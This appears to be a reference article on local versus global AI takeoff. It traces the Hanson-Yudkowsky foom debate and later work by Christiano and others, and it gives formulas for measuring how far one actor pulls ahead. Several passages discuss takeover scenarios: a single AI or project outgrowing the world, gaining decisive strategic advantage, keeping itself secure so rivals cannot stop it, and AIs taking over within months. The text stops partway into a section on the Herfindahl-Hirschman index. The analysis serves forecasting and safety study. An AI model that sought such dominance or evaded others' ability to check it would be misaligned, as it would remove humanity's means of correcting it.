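# Local versus global AI takeoff: whether one project outgrows the world or the whole economy accelerates together

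## What local and global takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it and changes the world's growth. In a local takeoff, one actor's capability or output grows much faster than everyone else's, so its share of the total rises steeply. The actor might be an AI system, a project, a company, a country or a bloc of countries. In a global takeoff, many actors accelerate together and no single actor's share rises steeply. Locality is how much of a takeoff's growth comes from one actor.

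The distinction took shape in a 2008 blog debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Robin Hanson, an economist, expected the whole economy to speed up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected one AI system to far surpass everyone else. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly until its capabilities are overwhelming.

The research group AI Impacts describes "takeoff" as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes timelines, which concern how long advanced AI takes to develop, from takeoff, which concerns what happens once it arrives.

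Writers on takeoff usually express growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At a steady growth rate of g per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. That is growth of about 2.3% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined "explosive" growth as growth in gross world product above 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years or less.

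The usual reason for expecting anything so fast is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a later takeoff model of Davidson's, describes this loop in stages. Early systems, such as the coding model Codex, speed up AI research a little. Somewhat better ones, such as systems that can predict good parameter settings, speed it up more. Autonomous systems near human level then do most of the research, and progress becomes many times faster. The last stages therefore take much less time than the early pace would suggest.

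That loop could run inside one AI system that rewrites its own code, inside one company whose models do its research, or through a whole economy in which everyone's tools improve everyone else's. Hanson began the 2008 debate with the economy-wide form, which is older. Makers use tools of type A to improve tools of type B, use B to improve C, and eventually use some later tool to improve A. Such cycles are common and usually run out quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

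### Two worlds with the same growth

Suppose the world's annual output rises tenfold over ten years, from 100 units to 1,000. One firm produces 0.1 units at the start, a thousandth of the total. The same global growth could leave that firm with two very different outcomes.

| | At the start | After ten years, local takeoff | After ten years, global takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
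| The firm's output | 0.1 | 800 | 1 |
| Everyone else's output | 99.9 | 200 | 999 |
| The firm's share | 0.1% | 80% | 0.1% |

In the local world, the firm's output grows 8,000-fold in ten years, which is about thirteen doublings, or one every nine months on average. Everyone else's output doubles once. That is still three times as fast as in recent history, when doubling took 30 years, so in a local takeoff the rest of the world can become a small part of the total without shrinking or even slowing down.

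In a global takeoff, the firm grows tenfold but its relative position does not change, because everyone else grows tenfold too. Forethought illustrates this with countries. If the output of the United States is eight times that of the United Kingdom, and both economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight however fast that rate is.

World output alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A tenfold rise in ten years is growth of about 26% a year in both, just under Davidson's threshold, and the totals could match in every single year along the way. The difference lies entirely in the shares. (Output is only one of the things whose share an observer might track. Computing power or research ability might give a different answer.)

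A global takeoff can also be fast. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky sketched what he thought Hanson expected, warning that he might be wrong. In the sketch, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and skills with one another, and the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy go through a "collective FOOM" that no single agent could carry out alone. Growth looks like ordinary compound interest with a much shorter doubling time.

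Hanson later set a demanding test for the local case in a 2017 blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. The post describes a local intelligence explosion as one in which an initially small system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. To believe in this, it says, someone has to believe that one team, small on a global scale, could become vastly better than everyone else combined at improving its own abilities. Believing that machines will become very smart, that they will do so soon, or that they will make the whole world grow much faster isn't enough, because all of that is true in the global case too. The firm with 80% of world output passes this test if output is the measure of power. But locality comes in degrees, and the test covers only the extreme. A firm that went from 0.1% to 20% would fail, though its share would have risen two-hundredfold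 and most people would want to call that fairly local.

### Locality, speed and continuity

Definitions of takeoff differ mainly in locality, clock time, and how sharply world output departs from its past trend. Two people can therefore agree that a "fast takeoff" is coming but have quite different events in mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by clock time alone. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Neither definition depends on anyone's share of the total, so both worlds in the table would get the same label from Bostrom and, if their totals moved together, the same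 label from Christiano.

A takeoff is continuous if progress comes without jumps. Continuity is easy to confuse with speed because jumps are fast, but continuous progress can also be very fast. The introductory site AISafety.info gives the example of Christiano's forecast, a "slow takeoff" that is continuous but still ends in hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising. If world output doubled in four years and then again in one, just meeting Christiano's condition, it would quadruple in five years, compared with sixty at the recent pace.

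Speed, continuity and locality can each vary while the other two stay the same. In the table's local world, a smooth tenfold rise over ten years leaves the firm with 80%. If the rise took a hundred years instead, about what a 30-year doubling time implies, and the firm still ended with 80%, only the speed would change. If it took ten years but came in two leaps, each after a breakthrough, with ordinary growth in between, only the continuity would change. If it was smooth and took ten years, but every rival copied the firm's techniques within days of their discovery, the locality would change, producing something like the global world with the same total and the same curve.

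People have long bundled these things together. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) described an argument over whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would look like "a breakthrough within a small group", known as fast takeoff, or like a continuous, distributed acceleration. This framing leaves no obvious place for a small group that pulls ahead smoothly or for a sudden breakthrough that everybody gets at once. Some later work, such as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, describes a model with separate outputs for whether capabilities jump, how fast the economy grows afterwards, and whether many comparably powerful systems share the capabilities.

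The three are defined separately, but they are not independent in practice. Suppose one project is a week ahead of its nearest rival. If capabilities double every 30 years, a week's lead makes the leader about 0.04% better. If they double every week, the leader is twice as good. The same lead time produces a much larger gap in capability when progress is faster, which is a reason to expect speed and locality to go together. This assumes the lead stays a week, but if faster AI also makes copying faster, the rival may soon be only an hour behind.

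### Local to an actor

Whether a takeoff is local or global depends mostly on how growth is spread among companies, not where it happens. A takeoff would be local if one company outgrew all its competitors, even if that company had data centres in forty countries. If ten rival companies in one valley sped up together, each copying the others and none gaining on the rest, the takeoff would be global when measured by company.

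Whether a takeoff is local also depends on whether the actors are countries or companies. Forethought puts the United States at roughly 25% of world output. If a country of that size rose to 80% while its thousands of firms all grew at the same rate, each firm's share of the world would be 3.2 times as large, so a firm that began with 0.1% would end with 0.32%. That takeoff would be strongly local by country but barely local by company, because no firm would have gained on its domestic rivals or come close to dominating the world.

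If one company's share goes from 0.1% to 80%, and statisticians credit its output to its home country, the country's share must end up at 80% or more. So a local takeoff by a company is also one by its home country, at least on paper, but a local takeoff by a country can happen without any one company pulling ahead of the others. (The country's government might or might not control the company.) Similarly, a takeoff by a single AI system would also be one by the company running it, but a company might outgrow the world by running many separate AI systems, none of which dominates the others. In 2008, Yudkowsky usually pictured the narrower case of a single coherent system improving itself.

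A claim such as "the takeoff will be local" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which actor would outgrow the world. Some apparent disagreements probably arise because people have different actors in mind. For example, one person may think a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world while another thinks the United States might, and both could be right.

In a global takeoff, many actors accelerate together, but not necessarily every human being. Yudkowsky argued, in reply to the collective picture, that even if AIs trade improvements freely, those improvements do not transfer to biological brains, so humans would be like a country in which nobody can invest. This could happen without any single AI or company pulling ahead.

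### Why the distinction matters

Takeoff is a process, and several related terms describe positions or end states it might lead to. A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for an actor to achieve what Bostrom calls "complete world domination". A unipolar outcome is an end state in which one decision-maker holds final power over the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls such a decision-maker a singleton and allows that it could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. A unipolar outcome could therefore come about by agreement, without one actor outgrowing the rest. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers persist.

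Locality matters first because it affects how many developers' choices count. In the post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observed that most firms, cities and nations are much smarter and more powerful than most individuals, yet outsiders rarely need to inspect how they run themselves. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep them in check well enough. Those checks rely on the rest of the world being stronger than the organisation that misbehaves. If a once-small system became stronger than everyone else together, the checks might stop working, and safety would depend much more on whether that system was designed safely. Hanson thought this unlikely, so he concluded that society had much less reason to work on AI risk in advance. Someone who thinks it likely can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

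Whether takeoff is local or global also affects whether anyone can correct a leader's mistake. Bostrom listed what happens today when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system: competitors overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology spreads into it, and more successful societies give its reformers examples to cite. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. A takeoff that leaves several capable actors standing preserves at least some of them. It also preserves rivalry, and Bostrom counted arms races, which are costly even without war, among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

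## How the debate over locality began and developed

In June 2008, five months before the main debate, Hanson wrote a blog post called *Outside View of Singularity* about what earlier jumps in growth suggest about the next one. Forecasters who take an outside view look at how similar cases turned out, while those who take an inside view work through the details of the case at hand, such as the plan and its obstacles. Hanson thought that nearly everyone who wrote about the singularity took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors pile up when people reason about details.

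The similar cases he used were the starts of new growth modes, his term for long eras in which growth has a steady doubling time. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the next one followed the pattern, the change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in a week to a month. Even monthly doubling would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year.

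Hanson then addressed the worry that "an AI in some basement" might grow so powerful within a few weeks that it could take over the world. He agreed that early adopters of a new growth mode gain from it, but as he read the record, their gains had shrunk with each transition. So although he forecast extremely fast growth, he expected the next transition to create only moderate inequality between early adopters and everyone else.

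One reader objected that rivals can easily copy farms and factories, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a server, where outsiders would struggle to reverse engineer it. Hanson had expected such replies, and warned in the post that people would find reasons why the next case was an exception. He recommended "a wary open mind".

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky began the main debate in November. On the 12th, Hanson asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it wants to spend millions on a burst of improvement. It might sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the important improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor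 that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

UberTool is a local takeoff by a company, with no AI involved. Anyone who finds the company's plan absurd but believes that an AI built in a basement could outgrow the world has to explain what difference the AI makes.

Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. He also said he would be suspicious if UberTool talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in their tool wouldn't do that.

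The next day Hanson offered a real example. Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer, had proposed in a 1962 paper that people use computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly together. He then led a team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Hanson noted that Engelbart never expected to take over the world, but his team was as well placed as any to try an UberTool plan.

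Engelbart's project didn't come close to UberTool's imagined success. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should find a self-improving AI more plausible than UberTool.

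Yudkowsky replied by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two times in history when a "world takeover" had succeeded. He meant the origin of life and the rise of human minds, not farming or industry. He thought human brains took over and Engelbart didn't partly because advantages accumulate and partly because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns into a resource for its next improvement.

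Engelbart is only one case, and his team ran out of money, so it is an imperfect test of what a well-funded team could do. It is evidence against the idea that seeing the right tools decades early is enough. It is much weaker evidence against local takeoff by a system that builds better versions of itself, which is the scenario Yudkowsky cared about.

### How the question got its name

On 16 November Hanson posted "Friendliness Factors", a list of factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, using firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as his example. He reasoned that the more one competitor might dominate, the more everyone else has to worry about whether it is friendly.

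Yudkowsky objected in a comment that he used "Friendly" to describe an AI's values and behaviour, not its position, and that a mind more powerful than any other could still leave people alone. He wrote that it was "needlessly confusing" to call the post "Friendliness Factors" rather than "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

Hanson apologised and reworded a sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. So by the fifth day they more or less agreed about what sort of conditions would make a takeoff local, but not about whether AI would meet them.

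### What the odds were odds of

Two days later, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson summarised where he thought he and Yudkowsky stood. By his account, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed modestly about the route. Hanson expected brain emulations (software copies of scanned human brains, which he calls "ems") to come first, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI.

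Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put this at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

These odds are for a much narrower event than local takeoff in general. The actor has to be a single AI system that starts almost powerless, and the change has to be sudden and unforeseen. A company that outgrew the world over ten years by running thousands of AI systems wouldn't count, and neither would a country or an emulation. A literal reader might also exclude today's language models, because they get their abilities from training rather than hand-written rules, but Hanson was contrasting AI with emulation and would presumably have included them.

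The figure for Yudkowsky is also Hanson's impression of Yudkowsky's view. In the comments reprinted in the book, Yudkowsky neither disputed it nor gave his own number. Someone who puts the chance at "over 10%" may also still think the event probably won't happen.

Hanson was much less sure of his historical pattern than of his conclusion. On the same day, Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson put the probability of that at about a quarter to a half, and said it would be "only one or two bits of surprise" (one bit corresponds to a probability of a half, and two bits to a quarter). If he gave the pattern a 25% chance of failing and the sudden single AI less than a 1% chance overall, he must have thought the chance of such an AI was below 4% even if the pattern failed, so his scepticism couldn't have rested on the trend alone.

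The disagreement was largely about method. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had already tested on many cases of growth, and he thought it was a mistake to invent new ones for a distant event that nobody could check them against. Yudkowsky thought that old trends would stop being a guide once their causes changed. His example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, whose neurons all run at the same speed, produced that trend. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, he expected progress to speed up, however long the old curve had held, though he wouldn't say by how much.

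Yudkowsky's argument gives a strong reason to expect faster progress, but it applies equally to an economy full of fast minds and to one fast mind working alone. It needs a further step to support the claim that takeoff would be local.

### Each man's sketch of the other

Yudkowsky tried to supply that step on 3 December in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". To have a position to argue against, he described the AI scenario he thought Hanson considered most likely, a collective foom of many AIs that trade with one another. In this scenario, each AI has something like common sense in the fields it trained for and little ability outside them. Together the AIs may be more capable than any person, though no single AI is. The benefits reach trading partners and suppliers worldwide, including existing people and companies, although those people and companies may make up a shrinking part of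 the new economy.

Yudkowsky warned that he might have this "mostly wrong or all wrong" and might be attacking a straw man, as he said Hanson had done to him. He also noted that Hanson expected emulations to come before any of this.

His main objection was that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned, so improvements would stay with the project that made them. He also doubted that a system could match people at a job such as biological research without being able to learn many other jobs.

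He was unusually clear about what would count against him. He described one path in which researchers, rather than the AI itself, improve a system fairly smoothly until it reaches average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count as a hit against him "to some degree". The development of language models up to about GPT-4 fits that description fairly well. He more firmly ruled out a system that programmers push past the level of a very smart human and that then keeps improving smoothly without ever gaining insight into its own workings.

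Hanson's sketch of Yudkowsky's views followed on 9 December, after the two had argued almost daily for four weeks. It described a small team of geniuses who see deep into the nature of minds and build an AI that reinvents nearly everything from scratch and rules forever, like a god. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think this represented his views "even poorly".

### Twenty orders of magnitude in a week

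Hanson put numbers on part of the disagreement in "What Core Argument?", published on 10 December. He complained that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, where he saw little to discuss. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought that someone might soon design an AI that could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings. That is one doubling every 2.8 hours.

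Hanson argued that the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would not expect anything like this. In his view, real growth involves dozens of factors that speed up or slow down one another, and their combined effect is usually steady exponential growth. Anyone can get a curve that shoots to infinity by picking two factors that reinforce each other and leaving out the rest.

Yudkowsky said the figure didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules). He gave a different outline:

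- some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point
- an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology
- some more orders of magnitude after that.

Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, far fewer than sixty. But Hanson and Yudkowsky were measuring different things. Hanson meant total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so whatever takes it over must have about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and it presumably starts out with far less than one person. For the total to reach twenty, it would have to start about ten billion times below one person. Yudkowsky was counting improvements to an AI that had already reached a threshold, and he relied on nanotechnology for much of what came next. Much of the gap between their numbers therefore comes from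 where they started counting, so it is weak evidence about how fast either thought a mind could improve.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about how much human thinking could be improved on. Yudkowsky pointed to visible flaws, such as scientists chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas. He thought that fixing these alone would speed up the cognitive part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that someone can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

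On 11 December Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them, and further loosened his claim about how long a foom would take. He wrote that a foom lasting two years would still "carry the weight of the argument". A processor running at two billion steps per second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years, and he considered the whole range from a week to a century a narrow window.

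Hanson responded that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". This exchange is more relevant to the dispute over locality than the twenty orders of magnitude are, because it concerns whether everyone else can react in time.

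### The Jane Street motion

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011, in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones, "will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers in farming and industry did. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

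This is a far lower bar than the event in the 2008 odds, since no AI has to go from nearly powerless to overwhelming. How much lower depends on who counts as the first mover. Hanson told the audience that Edinburgh gained some advantage from being at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world, while northern Europe came closer to doing so. A company that ended up with 5% of world output would easily exceed Edinburgh's advantage but not northern Europe's. The motion didn't specify the actor, so two listeners who expected the same future could have voted on opposite sides.

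In practice the speakers argued mostly about what Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen. Hanson compared it to Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology with a few companions on an island. They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson thought it was like whatever makes New York a good city, which is spread over thousands of little things. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. One team could plausibly build the first working car, but it is hard to see how one team could get ahead on everything that makes a city good.

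An audience member asked whether a faster climb from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local outcome more likely. Both men agreed that it would if all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson added that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, had apparently argued that a seller whose ems ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. Hanson thought small advantages rarely have that effect. Yudkowsky conceded this one point to Hanson "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient".

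Over the course of the debate, the number of people for the motion, Yudkowsky's side, fell from 45 to 32, and the number against, Hanson's side, fell from 40 to 33. Hanson lost fewer votes, which made him the winner by one common way of scoring, though he later wrote that the result was probably weak evidence about him because contrarians usually win such debates. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific". The larger change was that twenty fewer people had an opinion, and Hanson told them they should be undecided.

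### Restatements, 2011 to 2014

A few days later Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. A team might find such an insight and build an AI around it, and that AI might then find the next insight sooner than all the other teams put together. If this happened a few times, the result would be a local takeoff. Hanson added that the advantages of silicon over neurons don't count, because every AI team has them.

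Yudkowsky cited humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees as evidence for large insights. Hanson thought that culture explained this dominance. In his view, culture gives a species only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then the benefits become large, so no great change in brain design was necessary.

By then each was also tired of how the other argued. Yudkowsky complained in 2012 about "reference class tennis", in which everyone picks a favourite analogy and refuses to leave it, and he said Hanson's was to farming and industry. Hanson replied in February 2013 that he claimed no hidden law and that the earlier transitions were only a "useful, if weak" guide. He granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over a few million years, while growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times,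 so one more factor was unlikely to cause another jump. He still described the foom as something that might take a weekend, though Yudkowsky had said four years earlier that two years would be fast enough.

Yudkowsky's fullest answer was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that is the final piece in the book of the debate. In 2008 he had written that it never occurred to him that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions. The report proposed that researchers write down formal models of an intelligence explosion and state how each one relates to history, so that evidence could rule some of them out. It centres on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. One question he connected to those returns was whether to expect a foom in one project or across the whole economy.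 If the returns are high enough, a project that reinvests everything can pull ahead through its own work, but if they are low, it also needs everyone else's improvements.

Yudkowsky also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. Hanson had already modelled a speedup in which firms turn computers into skilled labour by running ems (emulations of human brains), and found that the economy would double within months. Yudkowsky did not count this as an intelligence explosion because the model contained no agent smarter than an existing human.

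The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky continued in 2014, when Hanson read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He objected that Bostrom spent most of 300 pages on how to control a suddenly powerful AI and hardly argued that one would arise. Since the rest of the world already tries its best to innovate, Hanson asked what would let one small project innovate faster than everyone else combined. He argued that a feedback loop wouldn't explain this if it worked nearly as well for software outside the project. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

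He made one exception. He could see how emulations might bring a sudden gain, because an em that almost works isn't much use. That matters for reading his odds from 2008, which covered only hand-coded AI. The route that he himself considered most likely was also the one on which he found a sudden jump easiest to imagine, and the figure of less than 1% left it out. (A sudden jump could still be global if several firms finished their ems at about the same time.)

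### From locality to speed

Christiano's 2018 essay moved attention to the speed of takeoff. He argued, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", that the main disagreement is about what happens before a superintelligent AI exists, not after. If takeoff is slow in his sense, AI will already have changed the world a great deal by then. The four-year doubling in his definition means growth of about 19% a year.

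This matters for locality because a small project with a new idea must outgrow a much stronger world if weaker AI has already doubled the world's output. But people who adopted Christiano's definition could argue for years without asking who produced that output.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's essay and then discussed it with him directly and at length. They had changed the main question of the debate. In 2008 Hanson had agreed with Yudkowsky that growth might become extremely fast, but disagreed about who would do the growing. Christiano's essay was about how gradually the world would approach such fast growth.

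Later writers have mostly focused on the speed of takeoff. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that early discussions were about whether a foom could happen overnight, but that few people now find this plausible because running experiments takes time. In its example, three years of progress happen in one, and a population of ten million digital workers grows to 270 million. The growth rate would be the same whether one company owned all 270 million or fifty companies owned a few million each.

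In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argued that takeoff speed explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. She suspects that many people who aren't worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. She measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress in fields such as batteries and robotics, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year after AI takes over the research. This is a better measure than a vague "superintelligence", but it again measures total progress, not whether that progress comes from one project or the whole economy.

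According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. This moves him closer to Yudkowsky on speed and danger. It is harder to tell whether he has also moved closer on locality, because "AIs" could mean copies of one company's model or systems from many companies acting together, and Yudkowsky had himself said in 2008 that he feared a nonlocal foom too.

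### What each man kept

Hanson has changed his forecast of the transition more than his view of who takes part in it. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought AI progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. He said his view might shift if he saw examples of single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, and in particular signs of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. The evidence about brains bears on the chimpanzee argument from 2011, which he evidently still considered open.

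Hanson restated his position in *AI risk, again* (2023), after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. If past trends continue, he expects the world economy to enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. (He takes the present doubling time to be fifteen years, half of Forethought's figure for countries.) In 2008 he had expected a faster change, with a transition of a few years at most and then a doubling time of a week to a month. Both forecasts are about the world economy as a whole.

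In another essay from that spring, *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson wrote that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A local foom seems to need all three at once. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader replied that lumpy and broad advances look strongly correlated, since an ability to improve oneself would be broad and would also produce fast progress. If those two always came together, the chance would rise to one in a hundred. Hanson's argument depends much more on how strong that correlation is than on how rare each has been in the history of ordinary technology.

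Yudkowsky's recent position on locality is less clear. Liron Shapira, who debated Hanson hoping to conclude the 2008 exchange, wrote in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* that he thinks Yudkowsky has given up on debating Hanson again and has already said what he wants to say. If so, Yudkowsky's answer is still roughly the one he gave between 2008 and 2013. He no longer insisted on a timescale of a week, said that two years would be enough, and accepted that small advantages don't usually let one competitor capture a market. But he still thought a single coherent system was likely to do most of the improving.

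Some of the assumptions behind that claim now look dated. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on whose predictions did better, argued that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated clever algorithms relative to more computing power. People still dispute how much credit each deserves. Even if the commenter is right, this weakens the case for a takeoff from a basement more than the case for locality, because a company that owned enough of the world's chips could pull away from its rivals without any brilliant insight.

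## How to measure locality

Measuring locality requires choosing an actor, a quantity and a comparison. The actor is whoever might pull ahead, such as a project, a company or a country. The quantity could be capability, AI research output, computing power (usually called compute), revenue or economic output. The comparison sets the actor's amount against everyone else's. Changing any one of these choices can make the same takeoff count as global instead of local. The Jane Street motion had a comparison but no agreed actor.

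### Four comparisons

Suppose the leader has 40 units of something, the runner-up has 20, and several smaller actors have 40 between them. A year ago the leader's share was 30%, and the runner-up's amount doubles every year. In the formulas below, x₁ is the leader's amount, x₂ is the runner-up's, X is the total for all actors, and t is the date.

| Comparison | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
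| Share of the total | s = x₁ / X | 40% |
| Ratio to the runner-up | R = x₁ / x₂ | 2 |
| Lead time | the L for which x₂(t + L) = x₁(t) | 1 year |
| Change in share | s(now) − s(earlier) | +10 percentage points |

Change in share most directly fits the definition of a local takeoff, in which somebody's share rises steeply. A company that has held 80% of a market for twenty years is dominant, but no takeoff is going on because its share isn't rising.

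Percentage points are a poor unit for that change, though. A rise from 0.1% to 20% and a rise from 60% to 80% are both about 20 points, but a firm has to do far more to achieve the rise from 0.1%. A better unit comes from the odds, s / (1 − s), which is the actor's amount divided by everyone else's. Each time the odds double, the actor has gained one doubling on the rest of the world:

relative doublings = log₂(odds now / odds earlier)

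Going from 0.1% to 20% of world output takes about eight relative doublings, while going from 60% to 80% takes about 1.4. The firm in the opening example, which rose from 0.1% to 80%, gained about twelve.

### How a constant lead becomes a local takeoff

People usually describe the AI race in months: one lab is six months ahead of another, or one country is a year behind. How much a lead like that is worth depends on the pace. If the runner-up's capability doubles every D months and the lead is L months, then

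R = 2^(L/D)

A leader with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly. The last column below shows the leader's share of total capability if it has ten rivals, all level with the runner-up.

| Doubling time | Leader's ratio to the runner-up | Leader's share, with ten equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 12% |
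| 6 months | 2 | 17% |
| 3 months | 4 | 29% |
| 1 month | 64 | 86% |

All eleven actors in this table go through the same acceleration, with the leader always six months ahead of the others. The leader's share rises while growth is speeding up. Once everyone's doubling time has settled at a month, the ratio of the leader to each other actor stays at 64.

The simplest model in Forethought's essay works the same way. With no trade and no copying, each country's output follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace of growth. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so the model has to break down before then. Two countries of different sizes move along the same curve a fixed number of years apart. If the larger would reach infinity in year 20 and the smaller in year 25, the larger country's lead is always five years, but its output is 1.25 times the smaller's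 at the start, 2 times in year 15 and 6 times in year 19.

The weak point is the assumption that the lead stays the same length. If a leader is ahead because it has made discoveries its rivals haven't, and everyone starts making discoveries ten times faster, the lead shrinks to a tenth of its length and the ratio stays the same. To keep the ratio at 1.4 when capability doubles monthly, the lead has to fall from six months to two weeks. But rivals also catch up by hiring people, building data centres and stealing secrets, and some of that may continue at a human pace however fast research goes. The ratio therefore depends on whether rivals are held back by research or by these other ways of catching up.

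Progress has already sped up in at least one part of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A hypothetical rival following OpenAI's curve six months late would have had a loss 0.011 higher than OpenAI's at the old pace and 0.078 higher at the new one.

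OpenAI used a small data set for these tests, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is one in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

Acceleration also makes the phrase "six months behind" ambiguous. It may mean that the leader was at the rival's present level six months ago, or that the rival will need six months to reach the leader's present level. The two are the same when the pace is steady. On OpenAI's curve, a gap of six months' progress at the old pace would take less than four weeks to close at the new one.

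### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists who study competition often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

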